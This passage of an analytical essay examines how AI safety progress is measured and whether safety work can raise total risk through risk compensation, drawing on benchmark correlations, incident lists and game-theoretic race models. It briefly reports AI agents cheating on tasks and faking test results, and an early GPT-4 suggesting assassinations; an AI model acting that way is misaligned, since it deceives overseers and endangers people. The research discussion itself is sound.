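| What the benchmark tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations (ETHICS) | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer (MT-Bench) | 79% |
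| Avoiding discrimination in decisions (Discrim-Eval) | 33% |
| Resisting human-written prompts meant to bypass safeguards | −31% |
| Not repeating the user's opinion back (Sycophancy) | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons (WMDP) | −88% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5 percent with one another. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. A company could therefore train a bigger model and present its higher scores as progress on safety, which the researchers call safetywashing.

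Small differences in how a test scores answers can change the result. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70 percent of the time when it says it is 70 percent sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a correlation of 95.5 percent with accuracy, while another, the root-mean-square calibration error, had one of only 20.1 percent. The Brier score adds together two terms:

(accuracy − confidence)² + accuracy × (1 − accuracy)

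A lower Brier score is better. Suppose one model is right 60 percent of the time and gives each answer 60 percent confidence. It is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.24. Another is right 95 percent of the time but gives each answer only 85 percent confidence. It is less well calibrated, but it scores about 0.06 because it makes fewer mistakes. Anyone who used the Brier score to pick the better-calibrated model would therefore pick the wrong one.

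A property can matter for safety even if it correlates highly with capability. Truthful answers may be safer, and more capable models may give more of them. Ren and colleagues infer that safety researchers should then work on other problems, because developers will improve truthfulness anyway. A benchmark that measures nothing meaningful would also have a low correlation with capability, so a low correlation doesn't show that a benchmark is good.

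These results are from 2024 and cover models such as Llama 3 and Mixtral, so individual correlations may have changed. Newer tests focus more on what AI agents do during tasks.

### Misbehaviour, incidents and probabilities

Researchers can count how often AI agents misbehave in tests, for example by cheating on a task. If two agents had the same score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but one cheated in 1 percent of runs and the other in 5 percent, the cheating rate would reflect something the index does not measure.

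A cheating rate is a little like emissions per kilometre, and multiplying it by the number of tasks would give a total, but that total would count an agent's faked test result in a student's homework the same as one in aircraft software. The rate in real use may also differ from the rate in tests, just as plug-in hybrids emit far more on the road than in official tests. Fuel-use data from real cars revealed that gap, and similar data on AI agents would have to come from the companies that run them.

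Counting real incidents avoids artificial scenarios but depends on what companies disclose. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a list from an organisation that evaluates AI models, includes 24 incidents from public documents, 21 from reports that Anthropic published about its own models and three from an OpenAI blog post. A company that published nothing would have no incidents on the list, so these numbers don't show that Anthropic's models misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's. METR also found more than 100 cases of cheating in its own evaluations but included only those it considered most interesting, so the list works better as a set of examples than as a count.

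Of these candidates, only experts' estimates of the probability of catastrophe directly concern the outcome people fear most. They could in principle put safety and capability effects on the same scale. If a research project made models easier to control but also more powerful, its overall effect would be a single change in that probability.

That change is hard to estimate. Suppose experts' estimates of the probability range from 1 to 50 percent, and a project lowers it by a hundredth of a percentage point. Their disagreement about the starting point is thousands of times larger than the project's effect. Reductions in probability also don't always add up. If two independent safeguards would each halve a 10 percent risk, together they would lower it by 7.5 points, not 10. And while an energy forecaster can check a forecast against next year's emissions, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't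 show whether its probability was 1 percent or 20.

None of these measures has a natural price, because a government would first have to define what it was charging for. It could fine a company for an incident, but it would set the fine by judging that case rather than by applying a standard rate per unit of harm.

### Training on human feedback

Without a common unit, people can count the same result as progress in safety, in capability or in both. Training on human feedback is the clearest example. Human raters compare pairs of answers from a language model, a second model learns to predict which answer the raters will prefer, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly.

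A person may prefer one answer because it refuses to explain how to make a poison, and another because its code works. Both preferences become the same kind of training data and change the same model parameters. A model that follows instructions more accurately is less likely to do something its user didn't want, but it is also more useful for almost any task, including harmful ones.

This helps explain why MT-Bench, which tests how well answers match human preferences, had a 79 percent correlation with capability. The correlation was still 64 percent among models without chat training, and some of the best of these did better than many chat models. Much of what people prefer therefore comes from a model's general ability.

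Supporters of this research reply that alignment directs a model's abilities rather than increasing them. Ren and colleagues dismiss many such distinctions because the benchmarks don't pick them up, but that is as much a weakness of the benchmarks as of the distinction. Tests in which the user wants something harmful can separate how a model's abilities are directed from how capable it is, because the most helpful answer is not the safest one. More capable models did slightly worse on those tests.

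Fuel injection also has two effects. It cuts emissions per kilometre, but it makes driving cheaper, which can lead people to drive more. A driver's yearly emissions include both effects, so they show the net result. Human feedback reduces harmful answers and raises capability scores, but there is no common unit for combining the two. A net assessment would also have to include any effect on how soon companies released their models.

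### Whether rough sorting is enough

A funding agency may not need a unit if it can at least tell helpful technologies from dangerous ones. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, take this approach. They suggest delaying technologies that increase risk and speeding up those that reduce it, and Sandbrink and colleagues divide the helpful ones into three groups:

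| Group | How it reduces risk |
|---|---|
| Safety technologies | Modify the risky technology |
| Defensive technologies | Protect against it without modifying it |
| Substitute technologies | Provide similar benefits with less risk |

Their model case is government support for low-emission technologies. This is a fair point in their favour, because people could see that replacing coal with solar power would lower emissions long before they agreed on the cost of a tonne of emissions.

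Sorting works well when a technology acts directly on a danger and does little to advance it. Sandberg's chapter *Differential Technology Development* gives the example of encryption that can withstand quantum computers, which protects secrets without helping anyone build such a computer. Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) adds flame-retardant building materials and aircraft safety engineering. Removing an AI model's knowledge of biological weapons is similar because it takes away a dangerous ability.

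Grey technologies are a harder test. Sandberg correctly describes carbon capture as reducing the emissions of fossil-fuel power plants, and uses it as an example of a safety technology for that reason. But if an oil company uses the captured carbon dioxide to extract more oil, total emissions can fall or rise, depending on how much other oil stays in the ground. Energy researchers can discover that they have misclassified a technology by counting the tonnes emitted, while AI researchers would have no comparable way to correct the label.

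Informed people also disagree about which technologies belong in which group. Nielsen notes that a missile shield looks defensive but may tempt the country behind it to strike first. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the idea of differential development in 2002, he listed superintelligence among the technologies worth promoting, partly because it could help against dangerous nanotechnology. Nielsen suspects few people would now put it on that list. He recommends that independent evaluators regularly reassess what counts as risk-reducing.

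Sandberg considers the approach "very clear" for AI: safety methods should arrive before powerful systems do. Yet he also says that sorting is less likely to work for general-purpose technologies and those with many indirect effects, and much of AI research fits that description. The order he recommends may still be right, but an agency can't use it to decide which group a particular project belongs to.

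Sandbrink and colleagues have narrowed their claim. The original abstract of *Differential technology development* (2022) proposed a principle for responsible innovation. A revision in December 2023 called the approach "one lens" for generating options that would then need wider consideration, and the published version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), renamed it. The approach needs much less precision as a way to find promising projects than it would as a rule for funding them.

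Measurement can make the sorting less subjective even without a unit of harm. Ren and colleagues found that intuitive arguments were a poor guide to which benchmarks tracked capability, and they want every new safety test to be published with its correlation to capability. An agency could use these correlations to question a project that is presented as safety research but is mainly expected to raise capability scores. It would still have no common measure for choosing between a project that makes models harder to trick and one that removes their knowledge of pathogens.

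## Whether safety work that makes AI easier to deploy can raise total risk

Total harm from AI, as from energy, equals harm per use times the amount of use. Suppose an AI agent makes a serious mistake in one task out of 1,000, and a company lets it do a million tasks a month, so it makes 1,000 serious mistakes a month. A safeguard that halves the error rate would cut this to 500 if the workload stayed the same. But if the company trusts the safer agent with three million tasks a month, the total rises to 1,500. The company might also release a stronger model that it would otherwise have held back.

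The extra work may be valuable, as a driver's extra trips can be, but it is harder to defend if the mistakes mostly harm people who don't benefit from the work.

### Risk compensation on the road

Risk compensation means taking more risk because an activity has become safer. Some people call it the Peltzman effect, after the economist Sam Peltzman, who reported in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled out improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously.

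Later research has mostly found less compensation. In *Notes on risk compensation*, Trammell (2024) says the evidence for a large effect is especially strong in NASCAR, an American racing series where going slightly faster can greatly improve a driver's chance of winning. But many studies of other activities have found little or no effect, and Trammell thinks compensation is probably partial in most cases.

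Some of the studies may have ended too early to detect compensation. Drivers need time to notice that their cars are safer, and governments may take years to raise speed limits in response. Compensation in AI could be delayed too. A safety technique that hasn't changed any company's release plans a month after publication may still do so a year later.

### A model with one developer

The model in *Notes on risk compensation* leaves out competition and asks how a single AI developer responds when other people do more safety work. S is the amount of safety work. The developer chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. The AI either causes a catastrophe at once or turns out to be safe, and the probability of survival is

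P = e^(−C/S)

The developer chooses C to maximise

P × (C + k)

Each unit of C adds the same benefit to the developer if everyone survives. The constant k measures how much better life without AI is than the catastrophe, in the same units.

A small increase in C raises the second factor by a proportion of 1/(C + k) for each unit, but lowers the probability of survival by a proportion of 1/S. The developer stops where these are equal, at C = S − k. If S is below k, it deploys nothing. Otherwise the probability of survival is

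P = e^(−1 + k/S)

This falls as S rises. The table shows the results for k = 1, first with no limit on C and then with a limit of 3.

| Safety work S | C without a limit | Survival | C with a limit of 3 | Survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 61% | 1 | 61% |
| 4 | 3 | 47% | 3 | 47% |
| 10 | 9 | 41% | 3 | 74% |
| 30 | 29 | 38% | 3 | 90% |

Suppose safety work doubles from 2 to 4. If the developer kept C at 1, the risk of catastrophe would fall from 39 to 22 percent. But the developer triples C, and the risk rises to 53 percent. Calculated the way energy researchers calculate it, the rebound is about 180 percent.

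The condition for backfire is also the same as for engines. Risk depends on C divided by S, and whenever k is positive, a 1 percent increase in S leads the developer to raise C by more than 1 percent, so risk rises. If k were zero, because the developer thought life without AI was as bad as the catastrophe, C would rise in proportion to S, and the chance of survival would stay at 37 percent however much safety work people did.

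Once the developer reaches the limit on C, more safety work no longer leads to more capability, and survival improves. Trammell expects a similar U-shape in practice and illustrates it with aircraft. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, nobody would use them, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. Early safety work therefore led to more crashes by making flight worthwhile. Later safety work greatly reduced the risk per flight, and airlines had little to gain by offsetting that reduction with more reckless flying.

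Demand for heating levels off in a similar way once a home is warm. For AI, much depends on how far developers are from the point where extra capability is worth little to them. A company that expects a stronger model to cure diseases or take over most office work is probably far from that point.

### The dangerous valley

The developer in the model isn't being careless. When S rises from 2 to 4, its expected payoff rises from 1.2 to 1.9, even though catastrophe becomes more likely. If everyone valued the outcomes as the developer does, the extra risk would be worth taking. Gillingham and colleagues similarly argued that extra driving should count as a benefit.

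But a catastrophe would also harm people who gain little from the AI. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this problem the "dangerous valley". A developer won't release a very unsafe system, because doing so would be bad even for the developer. A very safe system benefits nearly everyone. In between, a system can be safe enough for the developer to release but too dangerous for society.

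The model with a limit of 3 can illustrate how wide the valley might be. Suppose the developer still has a k of 1, but society values life without AI at 10. When S is 4, the developer deploys and the expected value to society falls from 10 to about 6.1. It doesn't return to 10 until S is above 11. Safety research that stopped between those points would leave society worse off, even though it would make the technology safer at any given level of capability.

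A developer can also enter the valley by mistake. Guest and colleagues warn that alignment work, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers intend, may create a false sense of security. In the model, a developer that thinks S is 4 when it is 2 sets C at 3 instead of 1, which raises the risk of catastrophe from 39 percent to 78 percent.

Guest and colleagues call alignment work extremely valuable and don't conclude that people should do less of it. They expect governments and developers to be able to manage these problems. They recommend outside audits and licences that let a regulator block a release. They also want strong security for a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, so that reckless groups can't steal and deploy it.

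### Safeguards that cover only weaker systems

The model assumes that safety work helps most at high levels of capability. Such work reduces the drawbacks of adding capability, so the developer adds more. A safeguard that helps only weaker systems has a different effect.

Suppose S is 2 and the developer has chosen a C of 1. A new safeguard makes systems up to that level as safe as if S were 4, but does nothing for stronger ones. Staying at 1 is now worth 1.56 to the developer, while going just above it is worth only 1.21. So the developer stays at 1, and the risk falls from 39 to 22 percent.

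Trammell therefore suggests that, other things being equal, researchers should prefer work that improves the safety of a system a company was going to release anyway, without making a much riskier one acceptable. But the most capable systems may need safety research most, and a company might have made its next product safer without outside help.

### Whether developers are holding back

A company can respond to safety work by taking more risk only if fear of the risk was holding it back. In a comment on Trammell's post, a reader doubted that AI companies were showing much restraint. If they would go ahead at full speed anyway, safety work reduces risk with no offsetting increase. Trammell agreed that there wasn't much restraint in 2024, but thought there was a good chance this would change as AI became more powerful and dangerous.

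Competition helps explain why companies that worry about risk may not slow down. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, recall an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, agreed but said a joint pause would be hard to enforce. In the paper's model, when the risk is low compared with the profit, firms keep developing regardless of what their rivals do. When the risk is high, each firm wants to stop only if its rival does too.

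*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes an extreme case. A catastrophe would harm every competitor equally, so that harm cancels out when each decides whether to deploy or wait, and they race as if the risk didn't exist. A safety improvement would then not change that decision, and people would keep the whole benefit.

Restraint became a more serious proposal in September 2026, when Amodei called for companies to slow the development of AI capabilities so that safety research could catch up. The heads of several other American AI companies soon expressed support, and more than 1,300 computer scientists signed an open letter asking the US government to support international work on the tools a slowdown would require. If the effort succeeds, risk compensation will matter more, because companies will be holding back models that they might release once they have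 a new safeguard.

The same reader added that, in a world with restraint, the company most likely to press ahead is the one that sees the least danger. Much safety research also helps people agree on how large the risks are, which makes such an outlier less likely. That benefit could remain even if companies used up the direct safety gains.

### When rivals use up a safety gain

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two hostile states racing to deploy a risky technology. In each round, a state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build, use a weaker version it understands better, or wait and learn more. A more powerful version improves its chance of winning but makes a disaster more likely. A disaster is equally bad for both states and worse than losing the race. Once a state has fully mastered the technology, it can win safely.

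In one of their examples, losing is 30 percent as bad as a disaster and one state starts ahead. A state that understands the technology well enough to use a weaker version has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster each time it does so. The table shows how the overall risk changes as the most powerful version gets safer. These risks are calculated from the model's rules, assuming the states settle on the least dangerous equilibrium.

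| Disaster risk per use of the most powerful version | What the states do before mastering the technology | Overall risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 22% | Both wait, and use the weaker version only if they are level | About 4% |
| 19% | The leader uses the weaker version; both use the most powerful one if they are level | About 10% |
| 16% | Both always use the most powerful version they can | About 17% |
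| 5% | Both always use the most powerful version they can | About 5% |

Reducing the risk from the most powerful version from 22 to 16 percent roughly quadruples the overall risk. After that, the states can't behave any more recklessly, so further safety improvements lower the overall risk. But even at 5 percent, the overall risk is slightly higher than it was at 22 percent.

More hostility makes the race more dangerous, but it also makes safety research more likely to help. States that are desperate to win use the most powerful version of a technology even when it is very risky, so they have less caution to give up. Stafford and colleagues therefore worry most about safety gains between rivals that are still showing restraint. Their example is fully autonomous weapons, which major powers have avoided deploying for fear of horrific mistakes. A partial improvement could persuade governments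 that the weapons are safe enough even though serious risks remain.

They suggest that researchers sometimes wait to share safety results until the results would greatly reduce the risk. In other cases, researchers could work on a less powerful version so that states have a safer option. Waiting has a drawback if a rival is about to deploy the dangerous version anyway.

### Safety research that makes waiting cheaper

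Safety research can also encourage restraint. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms and a safety threshold that rises as research improves. A disaster can happen only when the more advanced firm is above the threshold. Each firm can race ahead or keep pace with the threshold.

Let g be the speed of safety progress as a fraction of the firms' top speed, and λ the risk of disaster per period above the threshold, which this version of the model holds constant. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. Starting level at the threshold, the firms can keep pace permanently only if

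λ ≥ (1 − g) × (α − β)

while racing in all circumstances is an equilibrium only if

λ ≤ (1 − g) × α

Suppose α is 2, β is 1 and λ is 0.3. If safety progresses at half the firms' top speed, the two limits are 0.5 and 1. λ is below both, so the firms race. If safety progresses at 90 percent of top speed, the limits fall to 0.1 and 0.2, and λ is above both. Keeping pace with safety is now an equilibrium and racing isn't, because a firm gives up little by waiting for safety to catch up.

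But suppose researchers make it less dangerous to go above the threshold, so that λ falls from 0.3 to 0.05. The firms can no longer keep pace permanently, and they go back to racing. Research that raises the safe level of capability faster therefore supports restraint, while research that only makes it less harmful to exceed that level can undermine restraint. A real project may do some of both.

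Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, found another way safety research can change the effect of competition. In their model, developers divide computing power between safety and performance. Cheaper computing can make a disaster more likely if better performance makes a system much harder to keep safe. If safety and performance respond equally to extra computing, this happens when a 1 percent gain in performance lowers safety by more than 1 percent. A technique that brought the loss below 1 percent would make cheaper computing good for safety.

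### Safety rules without a speed limit

Safety work can still reduce risk in a race that nobody slows down. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three competing AI companies that each use 5 percent of their computing power for safety. With illustrative numbers, their race has a 75 percent chance of ending in catastrophe. Requiring each company to use 25 percent lowers this chance to about 54 percent. A common rule that slows them all down lowers it to about 4 percent.

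Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six leading AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The companies agreed to safety controls and audits, but not to any limit on speed. In the model, the audits can reduce risk but don't slow the race, because they don't change how much each company gains from speeding up.

A developer may also do less safety work of its own because somebody else has done it. Trammell calls this "crowding out" and distinguishes it from risk compensation. The two can occur together, and both make safety rules less effective. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) finds that weak rules can backfire if they apply only to companies that adapt general-purpose AI to particular uses. In that paper, suitable standards for both those companies and the original developer led to better results than no rules or rules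 for only one of them.

These results are theoretical, and their probabilities are not forecasts. Some experimental evidence suggests that competition affects how people weigh safety. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind in a simulated race were more inclined to choose unsafe development, and people also responded to their opponent's previous choice. But the experiment doesn't show whether a company would release a riskier model after a safety improvement.

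### Problems that leaders can see

In November 2025, Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, argued that some safety research could do harm by solving only the obvious problems. Company leaders and governments are unlikely to allow the release of an AI with a serious flaw that they understand. If researchers fix that flaw, the release comes sooner, which leaves less time to solve any problems that leaders don't understand.

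Suppose a company will release a powerful model once it stops giving dangerous advice, which will take three years. The model also has a subtler flaw that will take five years to fix, and the company's leaders don't recognise it. If extra research solves the obvious problem in one year, the model is in use with the hidden flaw for four years instead of two. Dai concludes that researchers should prioritise making hidden problems visible, which could be almost as valuable as solving them.

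Guest and colleagues described a possible example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot behaved in ways its developer clearly didn't intend. Microsoft could apparently have used existing techniques to make the problem less obvious, but those techniques might not work on more capable systems. The chatbot did little harm and made more people aware of the problem. A smoother launch might have made them overconfident in the methods.

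Some critics reply that leaders don't wait for obvious problems to be solved. In July 2025, about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the US Defense Department announced a contract worth up to $200 million with the company. If companies release flawed models anyway, fixing the flaws does little to bring releases forward. In the invented example, a company already set on releasing its model after one year would release it with one flaw instead of two.

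Others object that almost any improvement could be rejected on the grounds that somebody else might respond badly to it. Dai answered that people who build more powerful AI could use the same defence. A more capable model also does harm only if somebody deploys it too early or fails to secure it, yet many safety researchers still consider building it dangerous.

Dai's answer shows that reactions matter, but not how large they are. The argument is strongest when a specific problem is the main reason a release is delayed. It is much weaker when a company has already set the release date, or when solving the visible problem also helps with the hidden one.

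### The dispute over human feedback

Training on human feedback is the main example of safety research that critics think may have backfired. It makes models more reliable, and Trammell suggests that this may make some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones. This would be risk compensation even if the training added nothing to a model's abilities. Critics also have a separate worry, that the technique speeds up AI development by making AI more useful.

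Guest and colleagues describe an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained with human feedback to be as helpful as possible, before a second round of feedback training to make it less harmful. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI progress, this version suggested assassinating leaders in the field. OpenAI never planned to release it, so the second round probably helped to make a release acceptable. But we can't tell from this how long the company would have waited without that round, or whether it would have found another solution.

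Paul Christiano, who helped develop the technique, has defended the research. In Dai's summary, Christiano argues that researchers cannot work on some less obvious problems until they have solved more obvious ones. Controlling systems much more capable than today's may require knowledge and skills that people gain by aligning current models. A researcher who avoided human feedback because it was useful to companies might be less prepared for that harder problem.

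Dai questions how far the harder problem depends on the easier one, and whether the methods Christiano hopes for are promising. He also asks whether researchers could work on even less obvious problems without making current models easier to sell.

Part of the dispute is about what would have happened without the safety research. Guest and colleagues think alignment research's incidental contributions to AI capabilities may be small, because so many people are already trying to make AI more capable. The same reasoning reduces the credit safety researchers deserve. If companies would soon have developed training with human feedback to improve their products, the early research did little to speed up AI or make it safer.

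To settle the question, researchers would need to know how much earlier the technique arrived because of safety research, how much earlier companies released stronger models as a result, and how much the technique helped later safety work. They might be able to estimate the first from the history of the field. The other two depend largely on decisions inside a few companies.

### What a staged release could show

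When a regulator widens access to an AI system as it passes safety checks, researchers can directly test whether safeguards affect use. Suppose an AI that prescribes medicine makes harmful errors for 2 percent of patients, and a regulator allows it to treat 100 people. If better checks lower the rate to 0.5 percent and the regulator then allows 1,000, harmful errors rise from two to five.

Whether the safeguard made patients worse off depends on what the additional use of the AI replaces, just as the effect of oil from an old field depends on what that oil replaces. If doctors would have made harmful errors for 1 percent of the additional 900 patients, the AI prevents about four or five errors among them. If those patients needed no medicine, all of the AI's errors among them are extra.

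The regulator's records could show that access widened because of the safeguard, especially if the rules for each stage were set in advance. Even then, the programme would be a poor guide to how an AI company decides whether to release a much stronger model, because prescription errors are frequent enough to count and a regulator can stop the programme if there are too many.

### Where AI differs from energy

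Economists learned about rebound by watching millions of drivers respond to petrol prices over decades. If efficiency saves less fuel than a government expected, the government can raise fuel tax. The emissions have still done damage, but later policy can limit the total, whereas an AI catastrophe might leave no chance to learn from the mistake.

This difference doesn't apply to every AI harm. A company can count a model's wrong answers or failed tasks and withdraw the model if there are too many. Guest and colleagues recommend that developers keep the ability to withdraw models by providing access through their own servers. Once a company has published a model's weights, it can't recall all the copies.

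Far fewer people decide when to release the most powerful AI systems than decide how much to drive. A group that small may respond to a safeguard in sudden jumps, as in the race between two states, and its average response across past releases may not predict the next one. But a small group can also make an agreement, and a government could require a handful of AI companies to follow the same rule more easily than it could ask every driver to give up the extra trips that a more efficient engine makes affordable.

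Without a unit of harm, a government also can't charge for each extra use of AI the way a carbon price charges for each extra trip. It can still use licences or limits, but their design determines who benefits from safety research.

If a regulator in the one-developer model limits capability to 1, doubling S from 2 to 4 cuts the risk from 39 to 22 percent, because the developer can't respond by building something stronger. If the regulator instead allows any system with a risk of at most 10 percent, the developer can double its system's capability when S doubles and stay at the limit. All the safety gain then goes into capability, just as a binding emissions cap lets people use up the whole saving from a better engine.

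A risk limit still prevents backfire, and it lets people benefit from stronger AI as safety improves. But it is harder to enforce than a capability limit, because someone has to estimate the risk of each new system. If safety research makes assessors overconfident, they may approve a system whose real risk is well above 10 percent. A capability limit doesn't require that estimate, but the regulator has to decide when to raise the limit.
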